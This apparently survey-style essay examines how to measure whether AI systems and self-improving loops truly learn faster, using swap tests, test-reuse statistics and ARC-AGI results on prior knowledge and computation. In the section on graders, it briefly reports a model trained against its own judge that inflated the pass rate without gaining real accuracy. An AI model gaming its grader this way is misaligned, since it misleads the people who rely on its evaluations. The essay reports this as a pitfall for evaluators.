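Accelerating reward is still weak evidence of faster learning. The agent may have mastered one high-reward task or moved into an easier part of its environment. Since it runs only once, there is no otherwise identical agent to compare it with.

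### Comparisons that change one part at a time

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* sets out the missing comparisons formally. Let L be a learner, such as the controller of a robot arm that keeps missing a grasp, and let J(L) be its result on a test that the loop cannot alter. A learning procedure decides what experience to collect, how to judge it and how to turn it into updates. Applied to a starting learner L₀ with a fixed budget, the procedure produces a trained learner. The survey defines three claims:

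- **Behavioural improvement:** J(L′) > J(L). The new controller grasps better than the old one.
- **Later-learning benefit:** J(procedure(L₀ with A)) > J(procedure(L₀)). Here A is something the system kept, such as data, a skill or a piece of code, and it helps the next learner.
- **Procedure improvement:** J(new procedure(L₀)) > J(old procedure(L₀)). The revised procedure teaches the same starting learner better.

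Later-learning benefit comes closest to Chollet's criterion, but it measures the skill reached on a fixed budget, while Chollet measures the experience needed to reach a fixed skill. The two measures can rank learners differently when their learning curves cross. A later-learning benefit may also be only a jumpstart. If A contains a recording of a successful grasp, the arm may finish with more skill because it started with more. Testing the learner with A before any training would show whether it had this head start.

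The survey adds two requirements for a gain to count as recursive. First, the improver must write better learning procedures for new failures with the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs than it does without that knowledge. Second, it must use the knowledge to improve itself, producing a successor that outperforms both the version it came from and a successor made without the knowledge.

### The swap test

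*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) explains why watching a loop run cannot show that its improver has become better. In an ordinary run, the early improver works only on the early system and the later improver only on the later system. Gains may grow because the improver is better or because the later system is easier to improve. They may shrink because the improver is worse or because the system is close to its ceiling.

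In their example, two systems both score zero, and any improver, good or bad, adds 0.1 to the first system's score and 0.8 to the second's. If the early improver works on the first system and the later improver works on the second, the later one appears better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. Matching the systems by starting score doesn't help, since both start at zero. More runs don't help either if each system is always paired with the same improver.

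A swap test breaks this link. The evaluator gives the earlier and later improvers identical copies of a starting system and the same budget, then compares the systems they produce on tasks not used in selection. In one example Chen and colleagues describe, the updated improver of a loop called MetaRSI added 7.2 points to a system, compared with 4.9 for the original improver.

Many researchers instead run the whole loop twice and freeze the improver in one of the runs. This shows whether letting the improver change helped. But the two runs soon contain different systems, so the comparison does not show whether the later improver is better than the earlier one at improving the same system.

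A swap test also differs from a test of learning speed on unfamiliar tasks:

| | Swap test | Test of learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| What differs | The improver | The system after each round |
| What stays the same | Starting system, budget, final test | Tasks, feedback, computation, level of skill |
| What the evaluator measures | Skill of the systems produced | Trials needed to reach the level |
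| Must the tasks be of a new kind? | No | Yes |

A loop can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the later improver turns a given starting agent into one that repairs 75% of Python bugs, while the earlier improver gets it only to 65%. The later improver wins the swap test, but both resulting agents may need 100 trials to learn a new language. Conversely, loop B could have cut its trials from 100 to 40 with an improver that never changed. Meta-learning, for example, trains a model on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to new ones, often without changing the training recipe.

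An evaluator can combine the tests by giving the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and an unfamiliar family of tasks, then counting the trials each needs to bring the system up to the same level. If the later improver needed fewer trials, this would show that the improver itself had become more efficient at acquiring new skills. The comparison is harder to arrange when an agent edits its own code, because the same program may both solve the tasks and make the changes.

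### Why reused test tasks stop being unfamiliar

All of these tests need tasks that the loop has not adapted to, and a loop can adapt even to tasks it never sees. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, identify three ways a useless change can pass a test. If several candidates compete in a round, the winner may just be the luckiest. Over many rounds, the test is likely to pass a useless change at least once. Both problems arise even with fresh tasks each time. The third arises when tasks are reused, because later candidates build on earlier results from the same tasks and the search gradually adapts to the peculiarities of those tasks.

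A loop gains information about the test tasks even if it learns only which candidate to keep. If it proposes eight changes and learns only which one won, or that none did, there are nine possible answers, which give at most about 3.2 bits of information. Over 200 rounds, that could add up to more than 600 bits. In Chollet's terms, any of this information that helps solve the tasks is experience.

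Chen and colleagues calculate how much a loop's score could rise if none of its proposals helped. With 99 useless proposals and independent errors, the loop would accept about four, and its score would rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of the test's random error. If that standard deviation is 3 points, the score would rise by about 7.5 points. Errors on shared tasks are usually correlated, so the figure for a real loop may be quite different.

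As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose REUSE, a method that shows the loop only which change was accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. It divides a fixed allowance for error among all the sequences of decisions that could have led to the current round. With eight candidates per round and three earlier acceptances, there are about 660 million such sequences by round 200. Under the method's assumptions, the chance that at least one accepted change is useless stays below a limit set in advance.

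The experiment used a loop in which a small language model adjusted a program that classifies types of forest cover. When the loop kept whichever candidate scored best on 2,000 test examples, 75 of the roughly 390 changes it accepted over 30 runs brought no real improvement. In the worst method tested, the share was 20.7%. REUSE accepted about three changes per run instead of 13, and all of them brought real improvement. Its final system was about as good, with a real gain of 7.02 points compared with 7.04.

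In this experiment the useless changes did little harm, and reusing the test overstated the final gains by less than half a point under every method. That is reassuring for large tests of a simple task, but chance affects scores more when the test is small. The developers of SICA, a self-improving coding agent, chose among versions using a fixed set of 50 questions. REUSE also certifies improvement only on the kind of task in the test, so an evaluator of learning speed still needs to keep some families of unfamiliar tasks sealed until the loop has finished.

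New tasks do not help if the grader makes the same errors that the loop has learned to exploit. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained against its own judge. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the model's accuracy on hidden answers stayed at 20%. Judges built on other models accepted many of the same wrong answers.

### How often researchers run these tests

Chen and colleagues also counted how often published studies provide the evidence their claims need. They searched for preprints that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, up to 17 October 2026, and found 114 that ran and evaluated an improvement loop. Of these, 90 described their own system as recursive self-improvement. The census separates five claims:

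| Claim | Evidence it needs | Studies reporting the key test |
|---|---|---|
| Product: the final system is better | Final and initial systems compared on tasks unused for selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Accumulation: gains build up over rounds | Independent tests across rounds | 27 of the 45 making the claim (60%) |
| Repeatability: the loop works again | Two or more full reruns, independently tested | 20 of 90 (22%) |
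| Improver gain: the later improver is better | Swap test with identical starts and equal budgets | 4 of the 26 making the claim (15%) |
| Compounding: improver gains keep growing | Repeated swap tests, with total cost | Not measured |

None of the five claims says that the system learns unfamiliar tasks faster. A loop could satisfy all five while working on a single kind of problem, so the census can show how carefully researchers test their loops but not how many loops meet Chollet's criterion.

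The gap is widest for claims about the improver. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported a related comparison, and the proposed method won in 22 of those. But seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, nine made other comparisons, and three used identical starting systems without stating that the budgets were equal. Chen and colleagues applied the rule about identical starts strictly. For example, they rejected a comparison in SwarmRSI because it carried forward research notes containing parts of solutions to the new tasks.

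Cost probably explains much of the shortage of reruns, since a single run may involve training several models. It explains the shortage of swap tests less well, because many of these researchers had already paid to run a comparison, but used it to answer a different question. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from the results, finding that some systems have improved how they make later changes in limited settings, but that nobody has established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

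The 60% figure for product tests is probably too high. An AI assistant first coded the studies, and a person then independently coded a random sample of 30. Where the two disagreed, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases. Among the sampled studies presented as recursive self-improvement, only 45% tested on tasks unused for selection, and 14% tested two or more reruns. Both percentages are rough estimates because that group had only 22 studies.

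## How much prior knowledge explains in the ARC puzzle results

Comparing two systems by how fast they learn is fair only if they start with similar knowledge of the task. Since nobody can measure that knowledge in bits, the puzzles in Chollet's first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), are designed to control for it.

### What a solver needs to know

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after", that all follow the same hidden rule. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new "before" grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell holds one of ten values, and the median puzzle has three worked examples (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The solver gets two attempts, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right.

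*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) reproduces a puzzle in which the "before" grid contains a big object and some scattered dots. The rule is to shrink the object and give it the colour of the dots. If the dots in the first example are red, a solver might guess that the answer is always red. A second example with blue dots and a blue answer would rule out that guess but still fit "copy the colour of the dots". The solver can work out how much to shrink the object in the same way, then draw the answer for the test grid.

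Solving an ARC puzzle takes some prior knowledge. The solver has to see a patch of touching cells as one object and recognise a shape at a different size. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has studied such concepts under the name Core Knowledge. They cover objects, agents with goals, number and simple geometry, and children typically have them before the age of four. ARC puzzles are meant to require no other prior knowledge, so language and facts about the world should not help.

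Every puzzle also has its own rule, and official scores come from unpublished puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "private" puzzles and 120 "semi-private" ones. The semi-private puzzles could leak because the organisers use them to test commercial models over the internet. Another 120 evaluation puzzles are public, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026).

ARC-AGI-1 was vulnerable to brute force. Liao and Gu list a search through possible rules that solved 40% of its private puzzles without any training. Case and Danger (2026) explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that, for ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each new one. People still do well on ARC-AGI-2. Two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and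 at least two solved it. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes.

All of this limits the knowledge a puzzle requires, but a solver could still bring more, for example from practicing on 100,000 similar puzzles.

### Language models and the ARC colour code

Large language models learn from much of the internet, where the public ARC puzzles and their answers are easy to find. When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it each grid as rows of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits when it displays the grids. Nothing about the digit 6 suggests magenta, so the model had almost certainly learned the colours from ARC material in its training data.

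This is good evidence that the model had prior knowledge of the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the model was trained on the hidden puzzles. A model can do well on hidden puzzles without having memorised any of them if they closely resemble public ones and it has trained enough on those. Chollet and colleagues believe this is happening on both benchmarks, but they cannot say how much it raises scores or whether developers intended it.

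They also claim more broadly that a reasoning model's performance is tied to its knowledge. They say these models reliably handle a field if the training data covers it well and answers can be checked automatically, and that human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in this way. As evidence, they point to the successes of 2025 in ARC-AGI-2, olympiad mathematics and competitive programming, which all meet both conditions. This evidence is correlational, since nobody varied a model's knowledge of a field and measured the effect on its reasoning.

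Later successes fit the claim only if "coverage" is defined quite loosely. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with the AI model Claude. Mathematics meets both conditions, since it has a huge literature and proofs that a computer can check, but no training set contained that proof.

Models that had done well on ARC-AGI-1 did badly on ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the pseudonymous researcher mvakde takes this to mean that they had learned to solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles rather than to reason in general. But systems with hardly any preparation dropped just as steeply. CompressARC, a program by Liao and Gu that trains only on the puzzle it is solving, scores 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 is harder, so even a system with a real but limited ability to learn would be expected to score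 lower on it.

The main defence of the language models is that a hidden puzzle still requires a combination of ideas that the model has not met. Chollet partly accepts this. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), he says that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1 has some fluid intelligence and is not relying purely on memorised skill, though the result does not show much about how intelligent it is. This seems fair, because a model cannot solve a puzzle with a new rule by recalling a stored answer, but experience with thousands of similar rules can make the new rule much more familiar.

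VARC, a network with 18 million parameters that treats the puzzles as images, gives a rough idea of how much practice on similar puzzles can raise a score. Its published score on ARC-AGI-1 is 54.5%, after training that included 400,000 generated example pairs. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) reports a best score of 40.0% without the generated pairs. Other training settings also differed, so the generated pairs may not account for the whole gap.

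### CompressARC: learning from a single puzzle

One way to test how much knowledge of similar puzzles matters is to remove it. CompressARC goes furthest in doing this. It has only 76,000 parameters, and they start at random values for each puzzle.

It is based on the idea that the shortest program that prints a puzzle's known grids will usually fill in the missing one correctly. Searching through all short programs would take far too long, so CompressARC uses a neural network to approximate the search:

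1. The network takes in a block of random numbers and outputs a guess at the colour of every cell in every grid, including the missing answer.
2. CompressARC estimates how many bits it would take to reproduce the known grids this way. Some bits specify the input numbers, and others correct the network's wrong guesses. The missing grid costs nothing because anything may go there.
3. It adjusts the network and the distribution of the input numbers to reduce the total. It does this 2,000 times, which takes about 20 minutes per puzzle.
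4. It reads its answer from what the network now puts in the missing grid.

In the puzzle with the dots, recording each answer's colour separately would use bits in every example. A network that copies the colour from the dots saves those bits, and the same calculation then colours the missing answer. Chollet's example of two points on a line showed that the shortest rule can fail on a new case, but a short description was enough to solve about a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

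CompressARC has no training data beyond the puzzle, but its designers built a good deal of knowledge into it. Rotating a puzzle, flipping it or swapping its colours changes the network's answer in the same way. The designers added one operation that shifts things by one cell and another that carries the largest value so far along a row or column. The network can also store tables, such as which colour belongs to which column. Liao and Gu say they engineered these features heavily, using the public training puzzles as a guide.

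The features appear to matter a great deal. Liao and Gu also trained a U-Net, a standard type of image network, only on the puzzle it was trying to solve. It solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles, compared with CompressARC's 20%. The U-Net also had a different training objective, so the network's design may not explain the whole difference. CompressARC solved 34.75% of the training puzzles, which had guided its design. Those puzzles may be easier, but some of the gap could come from what the designers learned from them.

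### A small transformer for 67 cents

mvakde's system is closer to an ordinary language model. It is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it learns from many ARC puzzles at once. An earlier post, *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, sets out most of the method:

1. Write each pair of grids as a sequence of symbols, one for each cell, with markers for the ends of rows and grids.
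2. Give each symbol a position in three dimensions: its row, its column, and a layer that separates "before" from "after". Each cell then sits directly above its counterpart.
3. Attach a list of adjustable numbers to each puzzle. All examples from the puzzle share the list, so training can store the puzzle's rule there.
4. Train the network from scratch to predict the "after" grids. The data includes the public training puzzles and the worked examples of the evaluation puzzles, along with rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies. The answers to the test grids stay hidden.
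5. Make predictions for several transformed copies of a test grid, undo the transformations, and submit the two most common answers.

Training and answering together took about an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card and cost 67 cents. The system scored 44% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

This design contains prior knowledge too. Using ordinary one-dimensional positions lowered the ARC-AGI-1 score to 24%, as did removing the shared list for each puzzle. The transformed copies teach the network that orientation and colour rarely matter, which Liao and Gu built directly into their network. mvakde dislikes the copies for this reason and hopes to do without them.

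The system also gets relevant practice from the other puzzles. mvakde notes that every concept in the evaluation set appears in the training set. When mvakde trained the same network on each puzzle separately, as CompressARC does, the score fell from 44% to 20%.

### What "trained from scratch" leaves out

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the best-known small system, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM drafts an answer, then revises the draft and a set of working notes up to 16 times. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a later variant that reached 50.0% and 8.3%.

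Chollet and colleagues classify TRM as a "zero-pretraining" method. It doesn't learn from internet text, but it trains heavily on ARC puzzles. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), the original recipe takes about 750,000 training steps, while the time limit of the 2025 competition allowed about 15,000 smaller ones. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) objects that systems like this absorb the benchmark's distribution into their weights. mvakde adds that the 7-million-parameter figure omits a large table of numbers attached to the puzzles, and estimates the total at 300 million or more.

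AlexNot, by Case and Danger, uses evolutionary search to find short programs that reproduce a puzzle's worked examples, keeping and varying the more promising candidates. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge guide the search, and there is no neural network to train. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

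That score is higher than the 7% and 8% of the small networks on the same benchmark, and AlexNot cannot have absorbed ARC answers from the internet. However, its prior knowledge is in pattern-matchers that people wrote. Designers of such systems can read the public puzzles, so hidden puzzles would give a cleaner measure. Case and Danger tested AlexNot on hidden puzzles in combination with NVARC, the winning entry of 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. NVARC had won with 24.03%, possibly on a different set of hidden puzzles, so the comparison is only approximate.

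The highest score for a small network is also the hardest to interpret. In the 2026 competition, whose winner scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, a model with 76 million parameters reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal, who describes it as trained from scratch. The model probably did not have the answers, because the public leaderboard uses a hidden, semi-private set of puzzles during the contest, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. But "from scratch" only means that training started from random weights. Faisal gives no details of the training data, which could have included a very large number of synthetic ARC puzzles. The score is over four times TRM's, but without those details we can't tell how much of the increase comes from better learning.

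### Which comparisons measure learning

The most informative comparisons are between the same system with and without practice on other puzzles. Three networks have been compared this way on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC, which learns from one puzzle alone, adds a fourth score.

| System | Trained on the target puzzle only | Also trained on other ARC puzzles |
|---|---|---|
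| CompressARC | 20% | Not applicable |
| mvakde's transformer | 20% | 44% |
| TRM | 19.6% | 37.5% |
| VARC | 35.5% | 40.0% |

The figures for TRM and VARC are the best scores that Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck obtained in each condition. They tried four amounts of training on the target puzzle, combined with five amounts of earlier training, including none. TRM's 37.5% is below its published score partly because they did not train it on all the evaluation puzzles together.

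TRM and VARC score about the same in the last column, but the first column shows that TRM depends much more on preparation. Without it, TRM loses almost half its score, while VARC loses about a ninth. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the difference between these two losses is large.

VARC also has more than twice as many parameters as TRM and a design borrowed from image recognition, so its lead in the first column could reflect a better way of learning or more built-in knowledge about pictures. The comparison between CompressARC and the U-Net is ambiguous in the same way, because training on the same puzzle controls for data but not for the knowledge the designers built in. Chollet conceded that this boundary between knowledge and learning ability is blurred.

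Comparing one system's scores before and after it practises on a puzzle comes closer to measuring learning itself. *arc tiny transformer models* reports that a 50-million-parameter transformer solved 9% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles after general training on ARC-style data, and 47.75% after also training on each puzzle's worked examples. The second figure allows two guesses and draws on 128 candidate answers, so practice does not account for the whole gain. Still, the gain is large enough that the system is evidently getting something from the examples. The general training may be what makes that possible, as it was for TRM.

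Comparing a small network with a leading language model is much less informative. The network was trained on little besides ARC puzzles, while the language model was trained on a large part of the internet, and its developers rarely disclose how many ARC-like puzzles they added to the training data. Successive versions of the same language model are no easier to compare, because the developers may have added more such puzzles between versions.

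A self-improving loop could have the same problem without anyone intending it, if the improver generates its own practice material and that material happens to include grid puzzles. An evaluator could check for this with a log of everything the loop trained on.

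## How much computation explains in the ARC puzzle results

An AI system can raise its ARC score without becoming a better learner by practicing on similar puzzles or by searching longer on each one. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 passed the nominal human baseline on ARC-AGI-1 for the first time, but it wrote about 57 million tokens per puzzle. It had only the few worked examples that a person would get, so whether it learned efficiently depends on whether efficiency is measured by examples alone or also by computation.

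### Should computation count?

Chollet's 2019 formula leaves out computation. One reason to accept this is that examples are often scarcer than computation. A doctor studying a rare disease can't get more patients on demand but can leave a computer running overnight. Computation also gets faster for reasons unrelated to the learner. On a chip twice as fast, the same program finishes in half the time but learns the same thing.

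Without a limit on computation, a very crude method does well. A program could list every possible rule in order of length, run each for a limited time, and keep the first that reproduces the worked examples. It would need few examples and hardly any prior knowledge, so it would score highly under the formula. But if the rule is 100 bits long, there are about 10^30 candidates of that length, and a machine testing a trillion a second would need about 40 billion years to try them all.

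Brute force is practical on easier puzzles. The best entry in the 2020 ARC competition solved 20% of the private puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second ARC benchmark. But 49% of the private puzzles were solved by at least one entry, and the successful entries mostly used brute-force search through programs.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competitions, plots scores against cost per task. Its *Leaderboard* treats efficient use of resources as part of intelligence. The plot connects each model's points at different reasoning levels, and these curves typically flatten as the model thinks for longer. Readers can use the curves to compare two models at the same cost, which a single score doesn't allow.

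### o3 at two budgets

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports how the o3 preview did on 100 semi-private puzzles at two settings:

| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts sampled per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle, at later prices | $26 | $4,560 |

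Attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. The extra computation raised the score by 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points for each doubling of computation. By the 2019 formula, the system is more intelligent at the higher setting because it solves more puzzles with the same knowledge and examples.

ARC Prize still considered the result a breakthrough, and argued that more computation would not have brought GPT-4 to the same score. GPT-4o, a later version, had scored only 5%. But search could raise an ordinary language model's score considerably. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* reports that Jeremy Berman reached 53.6%, at about $29 a puzzle, by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and revise programs for each puzzle. o3 scored 22 points higher at a similar cost,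 and the amount of search doesn't obviously explain that gap. Practice might explain part of it, since OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

These dollar figures are a rough guide to computation at best, because the cost of the same run depends on which token prices are used. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the cost of the lower-setting run on the 400 public puzzles as $6,677. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the prices of another OpenAI model, which raised the figure to $66,772. At the $80 per million tokens that ARC Prize adopted in December 2025, the run would cost about $8,900.

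Failed requests can also distort costs. The solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* cost $19.69 per puzzle on public puzzles and $38.99 on semi-private ones. Only 2,216 of 14,106 requests to GPT-5.2 succeeded in the public run, and the paper suggests that retries inflated the cost of the official semi-private run.

The human cost is no more certain. ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, but most of that was for their time. Its later analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also priced the brain's energy as electricity, assuming 20 watts and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the energy for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle that takes a person 2.3 minutes costs about 0.015 cents. An AI system could easily cost less per puzzle than a person was paid, yet far more than the energy the person's brain used.

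### Why more search did not solve ARC-AGI-2

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the version ARC Prize had tested. At its medium setting, the released model scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2* generally treats scores under 5% as noise.

The new puzzles make search harder by combining rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and put each into the hole that matches its shape. A brute-force program with 100 operations to choose from has 100 candidates to test if the rule takes one step, but a million if it takes three. Other puzzles define their own symbols. For example, a rectangle with two holes may show which colour to give every other shape with two holes. A list of ready-made operations is unlikely to include that rule.

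Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. By December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025). Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31% at $0.81 a puzzle, and a system that the company Poetiq built on it reached 54% at about $30. Poetiq's harness therefore added 23 points for about 38 times the cost, or roughly $130 for each additional puzzle solved, compared with $2.60 for each one that Gemini solved by itself.

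### Refinement loops

Chollet and colleagues describe Poetiq's harness as a refinement loop, a process that repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback. The previous section's puzzle, in which the solver shrinks an object and gives it the colour of some scattered dots, shows how one can work:

1. The language model reads the examples and proposes a program: shrink the object and colour it red.
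2. The harness runs the program on every worked example.
3. It compares the results with the known answers. The first example matches, but in the second the object should be blue.
4. The model reads this error and revises the program to copy the colour of the dots.
5. When the program reproduces all the examples, the harness runs it on the test grid. If time runs out first, the harness can submit the best attempt so far.

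Berman's evolutionary version generates many programs, scores each on the worked examples, and has the model revise the best ones to make the next generation. In 2025 Berman replaced the Python programs with instructions in plain English, and the system reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 with the model Grok-4, at $8.42 a puzzle.

The refinement loop gets no new information about the puzzle, however many times it runs. The error in step 3 follows from an example the model already had. In Chollet's terms, experience stays constant while computation rises, so the loop can be very efficient by the 2019 formula but very inefficient by the leaderboard's standard.

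A reasoning model does something similar when it checks and corrects its own work, and it sometimes does far more of this than the puzzle requires. Chollet and colleagues cite an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

Refinement also depends on being able to check each attempt. ARC puzzles come with worked examples, so a harness can reject a bad program automatically. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports one observer's objection that Poetiq's approach is specific to ARC and may not transfer to other problems. Chollet and colleagues agree that the harnesses they had seen were specialised, but they expect general ones wherever a task provides a usable feedback signal.

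### Test-time training

Test-time training changes the network itself while it works on a puzzle. A typical procedure is:

1. Start with a network that has already trained on many other puzzles.
2. Turn the new puzzle's worked examples into practice questions, for instance by hiding one answer at a time and adding rotated or recoloured copies.
3. Train the network briefly on these questions.
4. Use the adjusted network to answer the test grid.

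The winners of the 2024 and 2025 ARC Prize competitions both used this method. For the 2025 winner, NVARC, two researchers at NVIDIA fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters. It cost about 20 cents a puzzle to run.

Test-time training, like a refinement loop, uses computation to get more out of the same few examples. It looks more like learning than writing a longer answer does, because it changes the network's weights. But the rotated copies of the examples add no information about the rule except the designer's assumption that orientation doesn't matter.

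### What a system keeps after the puzzle

A system can improve greatly while it works on one puzzle and be no better prepared for the next. What matters for self-improvement is what it keeps:

| Method | What changes during a puzzle | What remains for the next puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | The model's working text | Nothing |
| Berman's refinement loop | The candidate programs or instructions | Nothing |
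| Test-time training, with a reset | The network's weights | Nothing |
| Pang's program search | The candidate programs and a shared library | The library |
| SOAR | The candidate programs, which later become training data | The retrained model |

The first three methods can solve puzzles well, but they are not self-improvement across tasks, because the system does not change from one puzzle to the next. It starts the hundredth puzzle with the same process for finding solutions that it had at the first.

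Pang's system builds a library of program parts that it can reuse. SOAR trains its language model on records of its own searches, including the programs they produced, and reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. Building on earlier work in this way fits the definition of a self-improving loop, but better results on more ARC puzzles could still come from learning tricks specific to ARC.

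Pang's library might also explain the low cost of Pang's system, which scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $2.56 a puzzle. Berman's system scored 79.6% but cost more than three times as much. The two systems also differ in other ways, such as whether they write candidate solutions in Python or English. A cleaner test would run Pang's system twice on the same sequence of puzzles, emptying the library after every puzzle in one of the runs. If the library helps the system learn, computation per solved puzzle should fall over the sequence only in the run that keeps the library. Repeating the test with the puzzles in different orders would guard against the later puzzles being easier by chance.

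### The 2026 competition

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The results don't include costs, so they don't show how much search the model used. The ARC Prize competition is more useful for judging the role of computation because it caps computation.

Entries run offline, so they cannot call a commercial model. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), by a team that built an entry, gives the limits as four L4 graphics processors and 12 hours for 240 puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

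Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% in the 2026 competition, compared with NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%. Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Chen's system cost 42 cents or less per puzzle, at most about a seventieth of what Poetiq's system cost when it scored 54%. The two systems were tested on different hidden puzzles, but the designers had matched the sets so that people's average accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point.

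If the limits stayed roughly the same, extra search on each puzzle cannot explain much of the rise from 24% to 91%. Chen may instead have started from a better base model, trained on more or better practice puzzles, used the three minutes more cleverly, or found a way to learn more from each example. Faisal attributes the year's gains broadly to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which doesn't distinguish among these explanations. Since the winning systems are open source, other researchers can test them by switching off the adaptation or retraining a system with fewer practice puzzles.

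The result was also surprising given ARC Prize's own expectations. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to high accuracy on these puzzles, while high efficiency still needed new scientific ideas. By December, competitors had achieved both at once. Either someone had the new ideas within the year, or engineering could improve efficiency more than Chollet and colleagues expected.

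### What falling costs show about learning

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

The cost per puzzle fell much more steeply on ARC-AGI-1. About a year after o3 scored 87.5% at $4,560 a puzzle, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64, or about 390 times less. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) suggests that this probably reflects fewer parallel attempts rather than a breakthrough in algorithms. Fewer attempts can't be the whole explanation, because o3 scored only 75.7% when it made six attempts, at $26 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 15 points higher for less than half that price. The survey also reports that Gemini 3 Flash Preview reached 84.7% at 17 cents a puzzle.

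Some savings have nothing to do with a model's abilities. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra, but a company can make such a cut without any technical change. Other savings come from better models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score on a broad set of tests at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI can therefore provide the same measured skill for much less money, but the smaller model may simply have started with more of the relevant knowledge.

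Cost per task also leaves out the cost of training. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a model with 150 million parameters that solves 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles for 0.07 cents each, using less than a second on one processor. The model had first trained on several large collections of ARC-like puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes generating more than 2.3 million synthetic puzzles to train a model of about 200 million parameters. Developers who train a system this way move computation from the test to training, and also give the system a great deal of relevant experience.

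Preparation is often worthwhile, since one round of training can serve any number of users. But because preparation can lower the cost per task, a fall in that cost is poor evidence of faster learning.

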